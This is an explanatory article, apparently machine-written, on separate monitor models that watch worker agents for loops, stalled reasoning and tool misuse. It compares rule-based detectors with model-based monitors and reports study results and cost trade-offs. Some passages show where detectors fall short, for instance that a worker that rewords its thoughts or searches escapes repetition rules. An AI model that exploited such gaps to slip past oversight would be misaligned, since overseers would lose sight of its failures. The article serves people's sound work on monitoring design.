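# Using a separate monitor model to oversee a worker agent: loops, tool misuse, and whether monitor size or monitor quality matters more

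## What a monitor model is and which failures it looks for

A monitor model is an AI model that reads another model's work as it happens and can step in when something goes wrong. The model it monitors, called the worker agent or worker, is a large language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools to search files, run commands, query databases, edit code or click through web pages. Over a long task, a worker may repeat a call that has already returned nothing useful, pass a tool the wrong arguments, or keep writing without making progress. Developers add monitors to catch such failures early enough to save the run, or at least to stop paying for it.

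The workers considered here make mistakes but do not try to hide what they do. Deliberate concealment is a separate problem. The main practical dispute is over what makes a monitor good. The evidence it is given, when it steps in and the form of its correction may matter more than its size.

### The worker's cycle and the monitor's place beside it

A worker runs in a cycle. It reasons in text about what to do next, issues a tool call, and reads the result, which is added to the input for the next round. The cycle ends when the worker declares the task finished or hits a limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual limits: a maximum number of turns, a timeout, a cap on retries, a budget, and a cap on recursion. If none covers the path the worker is on, the cycle can go on forever. These limits are crude because they end a productive long run and a hopeless one at the same point.

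A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of the cycle. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) writes it as τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each a is an action, such as a tool call, and each o is what the worker observes, such as the tool's result. A monitor has only the part of this sequence up to the current step, so it must judge the run without knowing how it ends, which is much harder than reviewing a finished failure.

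Upreti and colleagues place the monitor in a layer above the cycle and pair it with a controller that intervenes. This split between monitoring and control comes from the psychology of metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), defines monitoring as forming judgments about uncertainty, performance or progress, and control as changing the plan, strategy or effort in response. A system can be good at monitoring but poor at control.

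*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in use at Meta for coding agents that thousands of the company's developers use in their editor. Every few steps, the worker's program sends the run so far to an observer model and carries on without waiting. The observer returns a verdict, the name of the failure if there is one, and written instructions for correcting it. The program then inserts those instructions into the worker's conversation as a system reminder, so they become part of the input to its next round of reasoning. The user notices no delay, but the advice can arrive late, in some cases after the worker has already recovered.

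Agent systems had progress checks before they had this kind of separate observer. In *Magentic-One* (2024), an orchestrator model planned the work and assigned parts of it to four specialised agents for the web, files, code and the command line. On every pass, it also answered five questions in a progress ledger: is the request satisfied, is the team looping, is it making progress, which agent should go next, and with what instruction? A loop or a lack of progress raised a counter. Once the counter went above two, the orchestrator reflected on what had gone wrong, rewrote the plan and cleared the agents' contexts. The orchestrator was not an independent monitor, because it was judging progress on its own plan.

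### Looping, stalled reasoning and tool misuse

Looping means repeating actions or arguments without changing the state of the task. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, defines it precisely enough for a program to detect. Each step gets a signature xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), where κ removes formatting differences from the tool call aₜ and oₜ is the result. The step is a looping action if xₜ equals the signature of any earlier step. A repeated call that returns something new does not count. If an agent repeatedly checks on a build, each check that returns the same "still running" reply as an earlier one is a looping action, but the check that first returns a new status is not.

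Nanda and colleagues define "infinite loops" more broadly, to include making the same or similar calls three or more times in a row, repeatedly editing one file, and wordy reasoning that gets no closer to a solution. We call the last of these "stalled reasoning", which means continued output, whether or not it repeats, that brings the task no closer to completion. Tool misuse covers calling the wrong tool, giving it the wrong arguments, omitting a needed call, or trusting a faulty result.

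All three appear in the following invented run. The task is to email the accounts team the total of a customer's unpaid invoices for March.

| Step | Worker's reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the March invoices. | `list_invoices(customer="Halden", month=5, status="unpaid")` | empty list |
| 2 | The list may not have loaded. | same call | empty list |
| 3 | Try once more. | same call | empty list |
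| 4 | Halden may trade under another name, or a parent company may hold the account. | none | none |
| 5 | Firms file invoices by customer or by ledger, and each way has its merits. | none | none |
| 6 | So there are no unpaid invoices. | `send_email(to="accounts", body="Halden owes nothing for March")` | sent |

Step 1 is tool misuse because the worker requests month 5, which is May, when the task is about March. Steps 2 and 3 are looping actions under the exact definition, though a rule that requires three identical calls fires only at step 3. Steps 4 and 5 are stalled reasoning, since the worker writes new text each time but makes no progress on the task. Step 6 is tool misuse again because the worker treats an empty list for the wrong month as an answer about March. The loop is the easiest failure to spot but the least serious. If a monitor stopped it without checking the month against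 the task, the worker would just send the wrong email sooner.

### Why errors compound, and where the sum misleads

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, then all N steps succeed with probability pᴺ. At 98% per step, all 50 steps of a 50-step task succeed about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the familiar form of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to the tokens, or word fragments, that a model writes.

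The longest task a worker can finish at a chosen success rate s is H = ln s / ln p steps, where p is its accuracy per step. At 98% accuracy, a worker has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of finishing about 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes this effect, but states that the formula assumes step accuracy is constant and independent and the worker never corrects itself. The paper then shows that accuracy does not stay constant over a long task.

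Repairing errors before they do damage makes a long task much more likely to succeed. If the worker or a monitor repairs a share c of errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ᴺ. With p still at 98%, the 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time if half of the errors are repaired, and about 90% of the time if nine in ten are. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) builds on this by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as it goes, although it takes the division into steps as given.

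Real workers can recover from their own errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the worker recovered. In the failed runs, the worker made an error and did not recover. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive mistake by step 7, against a median length of 27 steps, and the most common cause was a false premise about the task or its environment. When a worker builds on a false premise, its errors are not independent of one another.

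*The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats independent compounding of errors as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. It reports that runs tend to end up either fine or badly derailed. This pattern matters more for a monitor than the 36% figure does, because many errors need no alarm and the ones worth catching are those the worker would not have repaired.

### How often workers loop and misuse tools

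The best figures from everyday use come from Meta, where Nanda and colleagues ran model-based classifiers over about 43,000 real coding sessions from five weeks. They found loops in 5.2% of sessions and tool-call failures in 14.0%, and 29% of sessions had at least one of these failures or departed from the user's instructions. Loops occurred in 2.2% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the worker and 3.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, a statistically significant increase even though Opus 4.5 followed instructions better. Tool-call failures occurred in 11.0% of sessions with Sonnet 4.5 and 11.1% with Opus 4.5.

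Benchmarks report far higher looping rates, partly because they use weaker workers and partly because they count loops differently. On CodeGym, where agents solve problems through sequences of tool calls, Chen and colleagues found at least one exact repeat in 29.0% of runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The share rose to 57.3% when the program around the worker summarised the worker's history to save space. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, flagged 60 of the 119 failed runs of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B as stuck, including one with 38 identical swipes in a row. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a test of planning over a graph of real-world knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks, while Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73% of the medium ones.

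*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard taxonomy of failures in systems of several cooperating agents. Its 14 failure modes come from a close reading of about 150 runs of five frameworks. A model then used the taxonomy to label 1,642 runs of seven frameworks on coding, mathematics and general tasks. The worker in most of these runs was GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Step repetition accounts for 15.7% in this larger set. That appears to be a share of recorded failures, not of runs, because the figures for all the modes add up to about 100%.

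Stalled work is harder to count because it doesn't have to involve repetition. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested workers with unreliable tools and found that in 48.6% of failed runs, the worker kept calling tools intensively after the first error without recovering. Zhao and colleagues looked at what workers did once a run could no longer be saved. In 15% of failed runs, the workers mostly repeated the same approach, and in 24% they mostly tried to fix the wrong problem. Fixing the wrong problem accounted for 39% of all wasted steps and repetition for 29%, so a monitor that looked only for repetition would miss the larger source of wasted steps.

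Runs that loop also fail more often. With compressed history, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of looping runs and 68% of loop-free runs; Chen and colleagues report corresponding rates of 48% and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hard tasks may well cause both looping and failure, so the gap probably overstates how much breaking loops would reduce failures.

### Detecting, acting and helping

Whether a monitor is worth running depends on three easily confused factors: whether it detects the failure, whether its response addresses the cause, and whether the worker completes more tasks as a result.

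Magentic-One shows that a system can detect a failure and still not fix it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, including 29 runs of Magentic-One. Magentic-One's loop check often fired, but the new plan typically changed the next action and kept the false belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Across all 95 runs, some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 and a response followed in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Claude annotated the runs, and nobody checked its agreement with human annotators. The sample also included only failed runs, so it leaves out any that a new plan rescued.

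Stopping a worker's loops may not help it complete more tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid its own loops, without a monitor, and the share of looping runs on CodeGym fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. The worker used a third as many steps, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same method raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success from 37.7% to 44.8%. Apparently, looping caused some of the larger model's failures, while the smaller model mostly failed for other reasons.

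### Measuring alarms

An alarm is true if the run would have failed without it, and false if the run would have succeeded. A monitor can therefore correctly detect a loop and still raise a false alarm, if the run would have succeeded anyway. Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62% of its loops on the easy tasks of *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of investigative agents, found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. The rule that worked for Qwen3.5 on the phone, three near-identical actions in a row, also flagged harmless scrolling by stronger models.

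Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm. Many studies also report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random failing case a higher score than a random non-failing one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare failures are, which matters a lot in practice. If 100 of 1,000 runs would fail, a monitor that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 raises 170 alarms, 90 of which are false.

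Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a separate monitor that read only the opening part of a run and judged whether the run was already unrecoverable. Its precision was 82%, and it flagged only 2–3% of the early extracts from successful runs. Recall was 18.2% when the monitor received only the task name and 28.8% when it also received the core requirements. Few of its alarms came before the run became unrecoverable.

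That gain in recall came from giving the same model better information, so it helps to distinguish a monitor's capacity from its quality. Capacity is the model's size, such as its number of parameters, and its general ability. Quality is how much the monitor's decisions improve the worker's results. Even a simple counting rule with no parameters could be a high-quality monitor for a worker whose only fault was repeating itself.

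*TIDE* (2026) found that larger models within a family loop less, but this result about workers does not show whether larger models are better at noticing another model's loops. Nanda and colleagues compared several models as classifiers of misbehaviour, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 did best across all categories. The comparison measured only detection, which is one part of monitor quality.

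## Catching repeated and failing tool calls with fixed rules

The cheapest monitor to run is a few lines of code that record the worker's tool calls and raise an alarm when the record matches a fixed pattern. It needs no second model, costs almost nothing, and always produces the same result for the same run. Several agent frameworks include one.

### Step limits

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain for building agents as graphs of connected steps, stops a run with an error when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The usual cause, according to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, is a cycle in which two steps lead to each other. Complex graphs can also reach the limit when nothing is wrong, in which case the developer raises it. The default in LangChain's core library is 25, according to *recursion_limit*.

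It is easy to misread what this limit counts. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi logged 17 model calls and 60 tool calls in a run that finished normally under a limit of 50. Another user explained that the limit counts scheduler ticks. Tools that the worker calls together in one round count as one tick, so the run had used only about 33 to 35. A plain agent uses one tick for the model and one for its tools in each cycle, so a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls. If the developer adds one step at the start of the run and another before every model call, the same limit allows only 16. Some monitors attach to the run as extra steps of this kind, so installing one can reduce how many model calls the worker can make before it reaches the limit.

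Hitting the limit also discards the partial result, unless the developer has arranged to save it. The reply in nirgi's thread therefore recommends separate caps on model calls and tool calls, which can end the run cleanly. It treats the step limit as a last resort, set at five to ten times the worst expected case.

A step limit stops every endless loop, but only after the worker has used all its allowed steps. It doesn't prevent errors in short runs, such as the false email that the worker in the invoice example sent at step 6.

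### Counting repeats

A repetition counter reacts much sooner, but its designer has to decide what makes two calls the same. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, switches its detector on by default and lets it halt the run. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* lists five patterns, which the detector looks for in the history since the user's last message:

- the same action with the same result, four or more times;
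- the same action ending in an error, three or more times;
- three or more messages in a row from the worker without user input or meaningful progress;
- two different action-and-result pairs alternating, six or more times;
- repeated errors from a full context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in.

The comparison ignores timestamps and event numbers, but it includes the worker's written thought along with the tool and the content of the action. The invoice worker wrote a new thought before each of its three identical calls, so by this definition it never repeated an action. It could have kept calling the same tool without triggering the rule, as long as it reworded its thought each time.

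Other libraries use different rules. The detector in Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* triggers on the third identical call in a row, or on the fourth call of an A-B-A-B alternation. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, leaves its detector off by default. According to OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, a repeat counts only if the model has seen the result before making the same call again, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Calls to other tools in between do not reset the count, but a change of inputs does. The documentation describes comparing inputs, not results, so a worker that repeatedly checks on a build might raise the count even while the build's status is changing. For such cases, the developer can weaken the detector's response for a single tool or choose which of that tool's inputs to compare.

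### A small detector at work

The following detector combines a step limit, two repetition rules, an error rule and an argument check.

```
before a call runs:
    if a required argument is missing or has the wrong type:
        alarm "invalid arguments"

after a call returns:
    add (tool, arguments, result) to history
    if the last 3 entries are identical:
        alarm "repeated call"
    if the last 4 entries run A, B, A, B, and A differs from B:
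        alarm "alternation"
    if the last 3 entries are the same error from the same tool:
        alarm "repeated error"
    if history holds 50 entries:
        alarm "step limit"
```

Suppose a worker is fixing a bug in how a program reads dates, and makes these 17 calls:

| Steps | Calls | Results | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | `run_tests()`, `edit("dates.py", line=12)`, `run_tests()`, `edit("dates.py", line=30)` | 3 tests fail; saved; 1 test fails; saved | none |
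| 5–7 | `search("parse_dat")`, three times | no matches each time | repeated call, at step 7 |
| 8–11 | `read("dates.py")`, `read("utils.py")`, then both again | the same two texts | alternation, at step 11 |
| 12–14 | `run("pytst")`, `run("pytst -v")`, `run("pytst tests")` | command not found each time | repeated error, at step 14 |
| 15–17 | `search("date parser")`, `search("parser for dates")`, `search("parsing dates")` | no matches each time | none |

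Steps 1 to 4 are ordinary debugging, and the detector correctly raises no alert because the edits and test results keep changing. A version that compared only tool names would flag the test, edit, test, edit sequence as an alternation. The error rule is useful at step 14, where the worker varies its command each time but never corrects the misspelt program name. Steps 15 to 17 are a loop, just as steps 5 to 7 are, but no rule fires because the worker rewords every search. The argument check finds nothing in this run. It would also have accepted the invoice worker's `month=5`, since 5 is a valid month.

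### Finding loops in bug-fixing runs

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested rules like these on SWE-agent, an open-source agent for repairing software. In the pilot, the agent worked on 30 Python bugs, with either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen3-Coder-Plus as the worker model. The rules flagged three signs of possible trouble: two identical calls in a row (a duplicate), a recurring sequence of the same or similar calls (a loop), and any call that returned an error (a failed action). When a rule was triggered, the program added a short message to the tool's result, describing the pattern and prompting the worker to reconsider.

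Loops of several steps are harder to find than duplicates and errors, so the pilot compared three ways of finding them. One ran Sequitur, an algorithm that replaces recurring stretches of a sequence with rules, on the sequence of tool names. Given search, read, edit, search, read, edit, Sequitur produces one rule for "search, read, edit" and records that it occurs twice. Another ran Sequitur on labels that describe what each call did and how it turned out, such as "targeted read", "edit with syntax error" or "test run with failure".

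The remaining version used Matrix Profile, a method for finding stretches of a series that approximately recur. It turned each step into 36 numbers encoding the length of the worker's reasoning, the tool, the arguments, the length of the result, the running time and whether there was an error. It then compared windows of w steps, with w set to 3, 5 or 8, by the distance

d(W, W′) = ‖W − W′‖ / √w,

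which is roughly the typical difference per step. The loop trigger fired when all three of the latest windows lay within 1.10 of one another. Even with the shortest window, it needs nine steps before it can fire.

On DeepSeek's runs without reminders, Sequitur found three loops using tool names and one using labels, while Matrix Profile found 36. Yang and colleagues concluded that tool names alone leave out the information needed to tell useful iteration from a loop. A worker that edits and tests five times produces the same sequence of names whether it is closing in on the bug or making no progress, and the difference shows only in the arguments and results.

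The Matrix Profile reminders seemed to help workers leave loops. The same pattern turned up again after 61% of DeepSeek's loop alarms without reminders and 50% with them. For Qwen, the rate fell from 63% to 35%. These percentages come from only 17 to 36 alarms per group, and the number of bugs fixed did not improve. DeepSeek fixed 21 of the 30 bugs without reminders and 21 or 22 with them, while Qwen went from 19 to 17 or 18.

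### Why wait for a third identical call

The duplicate calls give some reason to wait before sending a reminder. In DeepSeek's runs without reminders, the worker made the same call twice in a row three times, and each time it did something different at the next step. When reminders followed each duplicate, it moved on at once in 58% to 89% of cases, depending on the version. Three cases are far too few to show that the reminders did harm, but they suggest that an alarm at the second call mostly interrupts a worker that is about to correct itself. Yang and colleagues raised the threshold to three for their main experiment. Waiting allows one more wasted call, which matters more if the call makes a payment than if it runs a search.

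Reminders after every error had a clearer drawback. In one task, the testing program pytest was missing. The worker without reminders installed it, while the worker that received a reminder tried to write alternative code and returned to the installation only after more failures. Errors are often a normal part of debugging, since a programmer may trigger one on purpose to reproduce a bug. The average number of failed calls fell slightly, by 5% to 13%, in five of the six combinations of worker and version. But the worst case got worse in some combinations. With the version based on tool names, the highest number of times one tool returned the same type of error in a single DeepSeek run rose from 22 to 46.

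### What the reminders changed

The main experiment covered 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java, and added a smaller worker, Qwen3.6-27B. Each worker attempted each bug once without help and once with each of four kinds of help, for a total of 1,350 runs. The model Kimi-K3 judged whether the less clear-cut alarms were valid and whether the worker made a substantive correction within three steps. Fixed criteria decided whether the other two kinds of alarm were valid.

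| Rule | Fires when | Alarms | Valid | Substantive corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling Repetition | the worker makes three identical calls in a row | 164 | by definition | 20 of 164 |
| Blind Command | the worker edits a file it has not viewed | 86 | by definition | 41 of 86 |
| Functional Cycle | a sequence of three or more labels occurs three times in a row | 48 | 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Strategic Fixation | the last three windows are all similar, by Matrix Profile | 1,841 | 1,134 | 699 of 1,134 |
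| Failure Inertia | a tool returns the same error again within eight steps, with no change to the program or its environment in between | 154 | 110 | 100 of 110 |

Exact repetition occurred in only 34 of the 1,080 assisted runs, while the similarity rule fired in 570. The judge rejected 700 of the similarity rule's alarms, or 38%. The true share of invalid alarms is probably higher, because a human expert who checked 100 of the judge's decisions disagreed about the validity of 13 alarms, all of which the judge had accepted.

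The rule for repeated errors looks the most useful. It fires only after a second failure, and not if the worker has changed something in the meantime, which is roughly what was needed in the pytest case. Workers responded worst to alarms about identical calls. They stopped repeating after 80 of the 164 alarms, but in 60 of those cases they started repeating calls again later in the run.

It is hard to say how much of this the reminders caused, because the main experiment includes no matching figures for workers without assistance, and workers in the pilot sometimes changed course unprompted.

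The four kinds of assistance gave the worker different amounts of information. The simplest was a plain reminder, a fixed sentence stating what the worker had done, such as calling a tool with the same arguments three times. A second kind added a fixed line of guidance, and a third combined the sentence with the tool's result in a structured format. In the most elaborate kind, a second model, Qwen3.7-Flash, read the last three steps and recommended a next action. Across all the rules, workers made a substantive correction after 68% of the plain reminders, 59% of those with guidance, 53% of the structured ones and 56% of the model's recommendations. Guidance did better than the plain reminder where the remedy was obvious. For example, workers inspected a file before editing it in 11 of 14 cases when the guidance told them to, compared with 9 of 16 after the plain reminder.

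The comparison with the second model is imperfect. Under its advice, the similarity rule fired 1,124 times, mostly in streaks of up to 30 steps, while under each of the other three it fired about 240 times and never on two steps in a row. Still, these results don't suggest that a model-written message works better than a well-chosen fixed sentence.

More corrections did not lead to many more repairs. Out of 270 attempts, workers fixed 101 bugs without help, 105 with plain reminders, 104 with guidance, 99 with the structured format and 103 with the second model's advice. With plain reminders, workers fixed 15 bugs they had not fixed without help, but failed to fix 11 that they had, for a net gain of four. Each condition was run only once, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Token savings were similarly uncertain, since most of the confidence intervals included zero.

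### Abstaining, and the comparison with chance

A system can respond to an alarm by withholding the answer instead of nudging the worker. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withholds the answer if the worker makes a second malformed or failing tool call, or if the final answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor also logs words that express uncertainty but doesn't act on them. The checks take about 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the worker's model.

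The headline result looks impressive. With GPT-4o-mini as the worker on 600 tasks, the share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, while the monitor abstained on 33.5% of tasks. But an abstention counts as not wrong, so a monitor that withheld every answer would bring the share down to zero. The fair comparison is with a monitor that abstains equally often and picks its tasks at random. Such a monitor removes wrong answers in proportion to the answers it withholds:

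55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%.

Abstaining at random would therefore have achieved nearly 19 of the 23 points. The other four come from the rules picking out bad runs.

Those four points came from the rule about failing calls, which caused 139 abstentions. Without the monitor, the same worker had answered 85% of those tasks wrongly, compared with 56% of all tasks. The rule about numbers caused 62 abstentions and was right in only 24% of them, partly because it flagged list numbering and pieces of dates as unsupported figures.

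Even the small advantage depends on how Gurram scored the answers. Gurram first scored them by matching words against reference texts that described the task without giving its answer, then rescored the runs with a program that recomputes what the tools should have returned. The monitor abstained on 186 of the 475 tasks the program could check. The unmonitored worker had got 100 of those 186 wrong, whereas a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it. Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of labels, which explains part of the gap, but these results don't show that the monitor can find wrong answers.

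It did no better with three small open models, all scored by the original method. With Qwen2.5-7B, it abstained on 55% of tasks, and 31.3% were still answered wrongly. Random abstention would have left 24.7% wrong.

A fault in the set-up also caused many of the failing calls that the rule caught. The prompt gave the worker the names of the tools but not of their parameters, so GPT-4o-mini often guessed them wrong. Fixing the prompt was a better remedy than the rule. In a replay of runs whose prompt listed the parameters, malformed calls largely disappeared, the rule fired on 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than chance.

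### Rules about the data

Rules can also cover what a call does to the data. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an IBM system in which agents write and run code to process tables in stages. After each stage, a monitor that uses no model compares the output with fixed limits. It warns if a stage drops at least 30% of the rows, treats a loss of 90% as critical, and warns if the table grows at least fivefold or the share of empty values rises by 20 percentage points. It also tracks running time, cost and the number of rewrites. Khurana set the limits using 30 development tasks and chose 30% as a compromise, because many legitimate operations, such as totalling sales by month, shrink a table.

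In one task, the agents had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity across three files of hourly readings. The files had no header row, so the code treated the first line of readings as column names and then merged the tables on the wrong columns. This produced a valid table with 260 times as many rows as it should have had, and the program reported no error. The monitor caught the extra rows during a trial on 100 rows. The system then rewrote the merge to handle the missing headers, and the next attempt passed.

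None of the repetition rules could have caught this, because the worker made each call once and every call succeeded. The row count works because it measures the state of the task, and anyone who knows what a merge should do can set a sensible limit in advance. The monitor's overall contribution is unknown, because Khurana's ablation, which removed parts of the system to measure their effect, covered the code-rewriting and plan-criticism steps but not the monitor.

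### Reworded loops and pointless calls

Exact matching misses a repeated call when the worker changes something trivial in it. OpenRouter's documentation gives the example of a model that puts a fresh timestamp in every call, so that no two calls match. A developer can fix that by leaving the timestamp out of the comparison. Leaving out the changed input does not work for the searches in steps 15 to 17 above, where the worker rewords the input that matters, or for a worker that keeps restating one idea in new words. Similarity measures such as Matrix Profile catch some of these cases, but they also produce the false alarms that Yang and colleagues recorded.

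Valid calls that achieve nothing are even harder to catch. In 374 runs, Gurram replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool would still accept, such as a different city. The rule for failing calls fired on 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the swap.

Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty detecting needlessly broad exploration, such as reading a huge file to find one line. They flagged every search or read with unusually large output or an unusually long running time. Kimi-K3 confirmed only 799 of the 3,191 flagged steps as needlessly broad, along with 129 of 1,470 sampled steps just below the cut-off. Whether a broad search is wasteful depends on what the task needs and what the worker already knows, so they left this check out of the live rules and had a model review the surrounding steps after the run.

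## Setting up a model that reads the worker's run

A model that reads the run can catch failures that fixed rules miss, such as the same search repeated three times in different words, or a request for May's invoices in a task about March. But it costs much more to run than a few lines of code. The developer has to decide what the model reads, when it checks the run, whether the worker waits for it, and what form its verdict takes.

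Four published designs make these choices differently. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) includes AgentMonitor, which supervises an agent that reruns the experiments in published AI papers and tries to beat their results. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, built for teams of agents that browse the web and write code. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast monitor with a slow one for agents that answer hard questions through many rounds of searching. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tests the same monitor as a prompted model and as a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the worker's internal activations instead of its text.

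| Design | What it reads | When it looks | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMonitor | the worker's output as it streams, plus notes saved in files | continuously | the state of the run and an action, such as continue, fall back or stop |
| SupervisorAgent | the task, the agent's recent actions and a summary of its latest step | when a fixed rule fires | an analysis, one of four actions, and any text the action needs |
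| Deep-search monitors | fast: how uncertain the reasoning and the search results are; slow: the current step and four past examples | fast: every step; slow: after an anomaly | fast: normal or anomalous; slow: error or no error, with a suggestion |
| Companion, prompted | the last three steps | every two steps | a status, a reason and guidance |
| Companion, probe | activations from the last ten tokens | every two steps | the probability that the reasoning has degraded |

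### What the monitor reads

The simplest input for the monitor is the worker's last few steps. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, catches identical tool calls with a rule and uses a model to look for less obvious loops. That model used to receive only the recent turns. According to SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, it flagged ordinary batch work, such as adding a header to many files, as a loop because its input didn't show that the user had asked for it.

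The fix put the user's request at the start of the monitor's input and told the model to compare the arguments of each call, including file paths and line numbers. It also listed batch edits, repeated builds and productive debugging as things that are not loops. SandyTao520 gives no false-alarm rates before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The Companion's prompt has a similar gap. The version Khan and Khan print includes the recent steps but not the task, even though one of its four statuses, "drifting", means moving away from the task.

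The invoice run shows why a monitor needs both the task and the older steps. A monitor that read only steps 2 to 4 would see the call requesting month 5 but would have nothing to compare it with. If it read the task and only steps 4 to 6, it would have the right month but would miss the call.

Reading the whole run solves this as long as the run fits in the model's context window. SupervisorAgent instead keeps the overall task, the agent's own sub-task and a record of its recent actions with summarized results. It adds the record of every agent's actions only when it is checking for inefficiency. AgentMonitor keeps three files: a map of the code, a list of ideas already tried with their outcomes, and notes from the research literature. It writes the map once and then searches for details as needed, so it doesn't have to reread the whole codebase.

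The slow deep-search monitor also reads examples from other runs. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 describe what the worker did well or badly at each step of 500 past runs. When the slow monitor is called, it receives the two most similar steps from successful runs and the two most similar from failed ones. Each step is labelled by the outcome of its run. Successful runs often contain errors, so a memory built this way will hold some bad steps labelled as good.

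### How often it looks

Suppose a run lasts 40 steps, the task and instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each step adds 500. If a monitor reads the whole run after every m steps, its total input is

(40/m) × 1,000 + 500 × (m + 2m + … + 40) tokens.

Looking after every step costs 450,000 tokens, and looking after every fifth step costs 98,000. The worker also rereads its own history before each step, which comes to 430,000 tokens over the run. The first schedule therefore roughly doubles the amount of text to process, while the second adds 23%. Limiting the monitor to the task and the last five steps cuts the cost further:

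| Monitor's input | Every step | Every fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| Task and whole run | 450,000 | 98,000 |
| Task and last five steps | 135,000 | 28,000 |

Some services charge less for text they have recently processed, which would narrow these gaps.

A monitor that checks less often finds failures later. If the worker goes wrong at step 21, just after a check, the next check comes after step 25. By then the worker has processed another 49,000 tokens for steps 22 to 25, far fewer than the 352,000 that the sparser schedule saves. That saving may not justify the delay if one of those four steps sends an email or makes a payment.

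In Gemini CLI, a change by SandyTao520 delayed the model's first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and raised the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. This suits long refactoring jobs, but at least half of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process* ended before a monitor on this schedule would have checked them.

### Calling the model only when something looks wrong

If a trigger fires on the right steps, there is no need to choose between frequent checks and late ones. SupervisorAgent uses fixed rules as its trigger. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and other tools, it runs the monitor after an error, at every eighth step, after five identical calls in a row, or when a result is longer than 3,000 characters.

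None of these would fire on the invoice run, which has six steps, three identical calls, no errors and short results. With the tighter settings that Lin and colleagues used for short math problems, the third identical call would trigger a check, and the monitor could detect the wrong month before the worker sent the email.

The fast deep-search monitor relies on uncertainty instead. A worker should be unsure when its sources conflict, so high uncertainty alone is not a sign of failure. Sun and colleagues look for a mismatch between how unsure the worker is and how much its sources conflict.

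After each search, the program groups the top five documents by meaning and computes the searching entropy,

SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the evidence in group i. If all five documents agree, SE is 0. If they split three to two and count equally, it is about 0.67. The program also computes the reasoning entropy, RE, which measures how evenly the worker's probabilities were spread over the likeliest next tokens, averaged over its reasoning. From past successful steps, it fits a line that predicts the usual reasoning entropy for a given searching entropy:

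predicted RE = a × SE + b.

It flags the step if the actual RE differs from the prediction by more than two standard deviations.

For example, let a be 0.5, b be 0.4 and the standard deviation be 0.15. When the documents agree, the predicted RE is 0.4, so a worker at 0.8 gets flagged for being unsure about clear evidence. When the documents split three to two, the prediction rises to about 0.74, so 0.8 is within the expected range and a worker at 0.3 gets flagged for being too confident. If the differences are normally distributed, about 5% of steps in successful runs will also cross the threshold, but a flag only calls the slow monitor, which can still decide there is no error.

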